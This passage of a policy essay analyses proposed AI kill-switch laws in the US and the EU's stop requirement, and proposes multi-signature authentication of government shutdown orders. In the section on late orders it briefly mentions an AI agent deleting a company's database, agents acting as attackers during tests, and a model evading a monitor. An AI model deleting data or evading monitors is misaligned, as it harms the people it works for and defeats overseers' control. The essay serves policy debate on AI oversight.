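Senator John Kennedy says there is "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything about AI (WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The day before the attempt, Stanciuc reported that neither Kennedy's kill switch bill nor two other Senate proposals on AI had a timetable for a vote (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

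Feldgoise and colleagues also list legislation from Representative Kean and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and help create a kill switch. A governor's order mainly directs the state's own agencies, so a new duty on private developers would normally need a state law.

Congress could limit what states do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed preserving stricter state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

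The EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does, such as screening job applicants, not on how much its training cost. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count. The requirement will apply from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Separately, the Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

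| Measure | Who must have a stop | Who decides to use it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with large commercial AI systems | The company or DHS | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers selling advanced models in the US | The company | Awaiting action after the blocked attempt |
| EU AI Act's stop requirement | Makers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | Law, but not yet in application |

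Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power, but it doesn't work if the company refuses to use the switch. Lieu and Moran's bill covers that case, and most objections to it concern the government's role.

### Hospitals that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that rely on a model when DHS orders it shut down. A hospital might use the model to sort urgent scans, and an electricity company might use it to predict demand. Paul made a similar complaint about Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

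Supporters can point to the milder measures in Lieu and Moran's draft and to its requirement that DHS consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but that requirement applies when DHS writes the rules. When DHS issues an order, the draft requires the action to be proportionate to the incident and does not mention the harm that the shutdown itself might cause. The company notifies users after the order, which may be too late for a hospital to prepare.

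An official who can order only a full shutdown needs much better evidence of danger than one who can also suspend a single account. Suppose an incident will cause $100 million in damage if the danger is real, and shutting down the model costs its customers $50 million either way. If the shutdown would prevent all the damage, it reduces the expected loss only when the chance of real danger is above 50%. Suspending the one account behind the incident might cost $50,000. If that would also prevent all the damage, it is worth doing at any chance above 0.05%.

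Congress could require officials to consider the harm to customers when issuing each shutdown order, and let DHS exempt hospitals and utilities for long enough to switch to a backup. Hospitals would still need a backup that works, and an earlier version of the same model may not help if it has the same flaw.

The purchasing company can prepare for a shutdown order even though it can't appeal one. It should find out which models each of its agents uses and rehearse losing each model. If a model becomes unavailable halfway through a batch of invoices, staff need to know which payments have gone out and how to make the remaining urgent ones by hand. A replacement model from another provider should go through the same gateway, with the same limits. TechTarget's article also reports that some companies already include provisions like a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors.

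### Misuse of the power

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a developer it dislikes or silence a service that criticises it. In the draft, the same department decides whether an incident happened, chooses the response and hears the first appeal. "Loss of control" could include minor misbehaviour, which an official might use as a pretext for a shutdown.

The draft offers some protection, since DHS has to consult two other officials and report to Congress, and a company can go to court. Supporters could argue that the government will intervene anyway, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models, and that a specific law with a right of appeal is better than an improvised use of export rules. This is a fair argument for having a procedure, but it doesn't justify letting one department control nearly all of it. If a shutdown could begin before a judge approved it, requiring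 that approval within a day or two would slow an emergency order very little.

The criteria also need to be narrower. Klaassen and Frazier (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026) argue that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who triggers the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The draft is fairly clear about who triggers the switch, but it gives DHS wide discretion over what to shut off and when a shutdown is justified.

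### Orders that arrive too late

DHS has to determine that an incident "has occurred" before it can order anything. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, too quickly for any official to intervene. Even in July, OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers only after its staff had begun stopping the tests.

Delay matters less in incidents that continue for days. Three of the four definitions also require no damage, so DHS could act as soon as it learned that a model had evaded a monitor, before anyone was hurt. The duty to maintain a switch would help even if DHS never gave an order, because the company could use the switch itself. The government's power is mainly useful when a company knows about a continuing danger and won't act, or when the company needs pressure to act more broadly than it would choose.

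### Systems beyond the order's reach

The bill would do little about open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably isn't offering a "hosted service" or anything similar. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an open-weight model could fall under the bill, but shutting down its service would leave every other copy running.

The draft does not limit its definitions to American companies, so a foreign company that sells access to a large model might qualify. The draft also lets DHS investigate abroad where the law allows. But DHS would have trouble enforcing an order or collecting a fine if the company had no staff, computers or money in the United States.

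In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues for acting now because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies. A law that covers only those models could still prevent harm. It might push some attackers towards open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, though attackers who plan ahead already have reason to prefer them.

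### A shutdown order with five keys

A forged shutdown order could disable thousands of businesses without the attacker breaking into any of them. Under the draft, DHS would send its order to the company, which would operate the switch, so a forger would have to deceive the company's staff. If the company connected government orders directly to the switch to save time, a stolen government key could be enough to trigger a shutdown.

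The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act contains no method for checking that an order is genuine. The EU AI Act's stop requirement does not call for signed orders either. Under Kennedy's proposal the company decides, so there would be no government order to sign, but the company would still need to authenticate its own staff.

Digital signatures could fill this gap. The government could write an order with the developer's name, the exact model and version, the action, start and expiry times, and a nonce, then have several officials sign it with separate keys. For example, DHS, the Commerce Department, the Director of National Intelligence, a federal judge and an independent technical body could each hold one key, and any three signatures could be enough.

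The developer's system would check the expiry time and nonce as the gateway does for a payment. It would also check that at least three different key-holders had validly signed exactly the same text and that the order named the developer's own model. It would then carry out only the action in the order, so an attacker could not turn an order to suspend one account into an order to shut down the model.

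Requiring three of five signatures protects against both stolen keys and absent officials. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key, and each official has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can forge an order | Chance that too few officials are reachable |
|---|---|---|
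| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | About 1 in 3,400 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures would make forgery extremely unlikely, but a genuine order would fail 41% of the time. Requiring three of the five would make both forgery and the failure of a genuine order less likely than with a single key.

These figures are too optimistic if the keys have a common weakness. One flaw could expose all five if they were stored in the same kind of device. Three of the suggested key-holders also serve under the same president, who could pressure them all at once. If the main worry is political misuse, one of the three required signatures should have to come from the judge or the technical body. That would reduce the risk of abuse but add a delay whenever neither was available.

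The officials could use ordinary signatures, which would show who approved the order and make those officials easier to hold to account. They could instead use a threshold signature scheme, which divides one private key into five shares and lets any three holders jointly produce a single signature without assembling the key in one place. This simplifies the developer's check, but the signature may not reveal which three took part.

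The developer must also decide how to handle an order that fails the checks. A gateway should refuse a payment if it can't verify the authorisation, but ignoring an unverified shutdown order could let a real emergency continue, and obeying one would let anyone shut down a widely used model. The developer could treat the order as an alert, call DHS on a number it already had, and prepare the shutdown while it waited for an answer.

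Restart orders need the same protection, since an attacker who forged one could reactivate a dangerous system. When DHS writes its rules, it could require several signatures on both shutdown and restart orders, and test the process by ordering the suspension of a dummy account. Valid signatures would show that the key-holders had approved the order, but a court would still have to decide whether the incident justified it.
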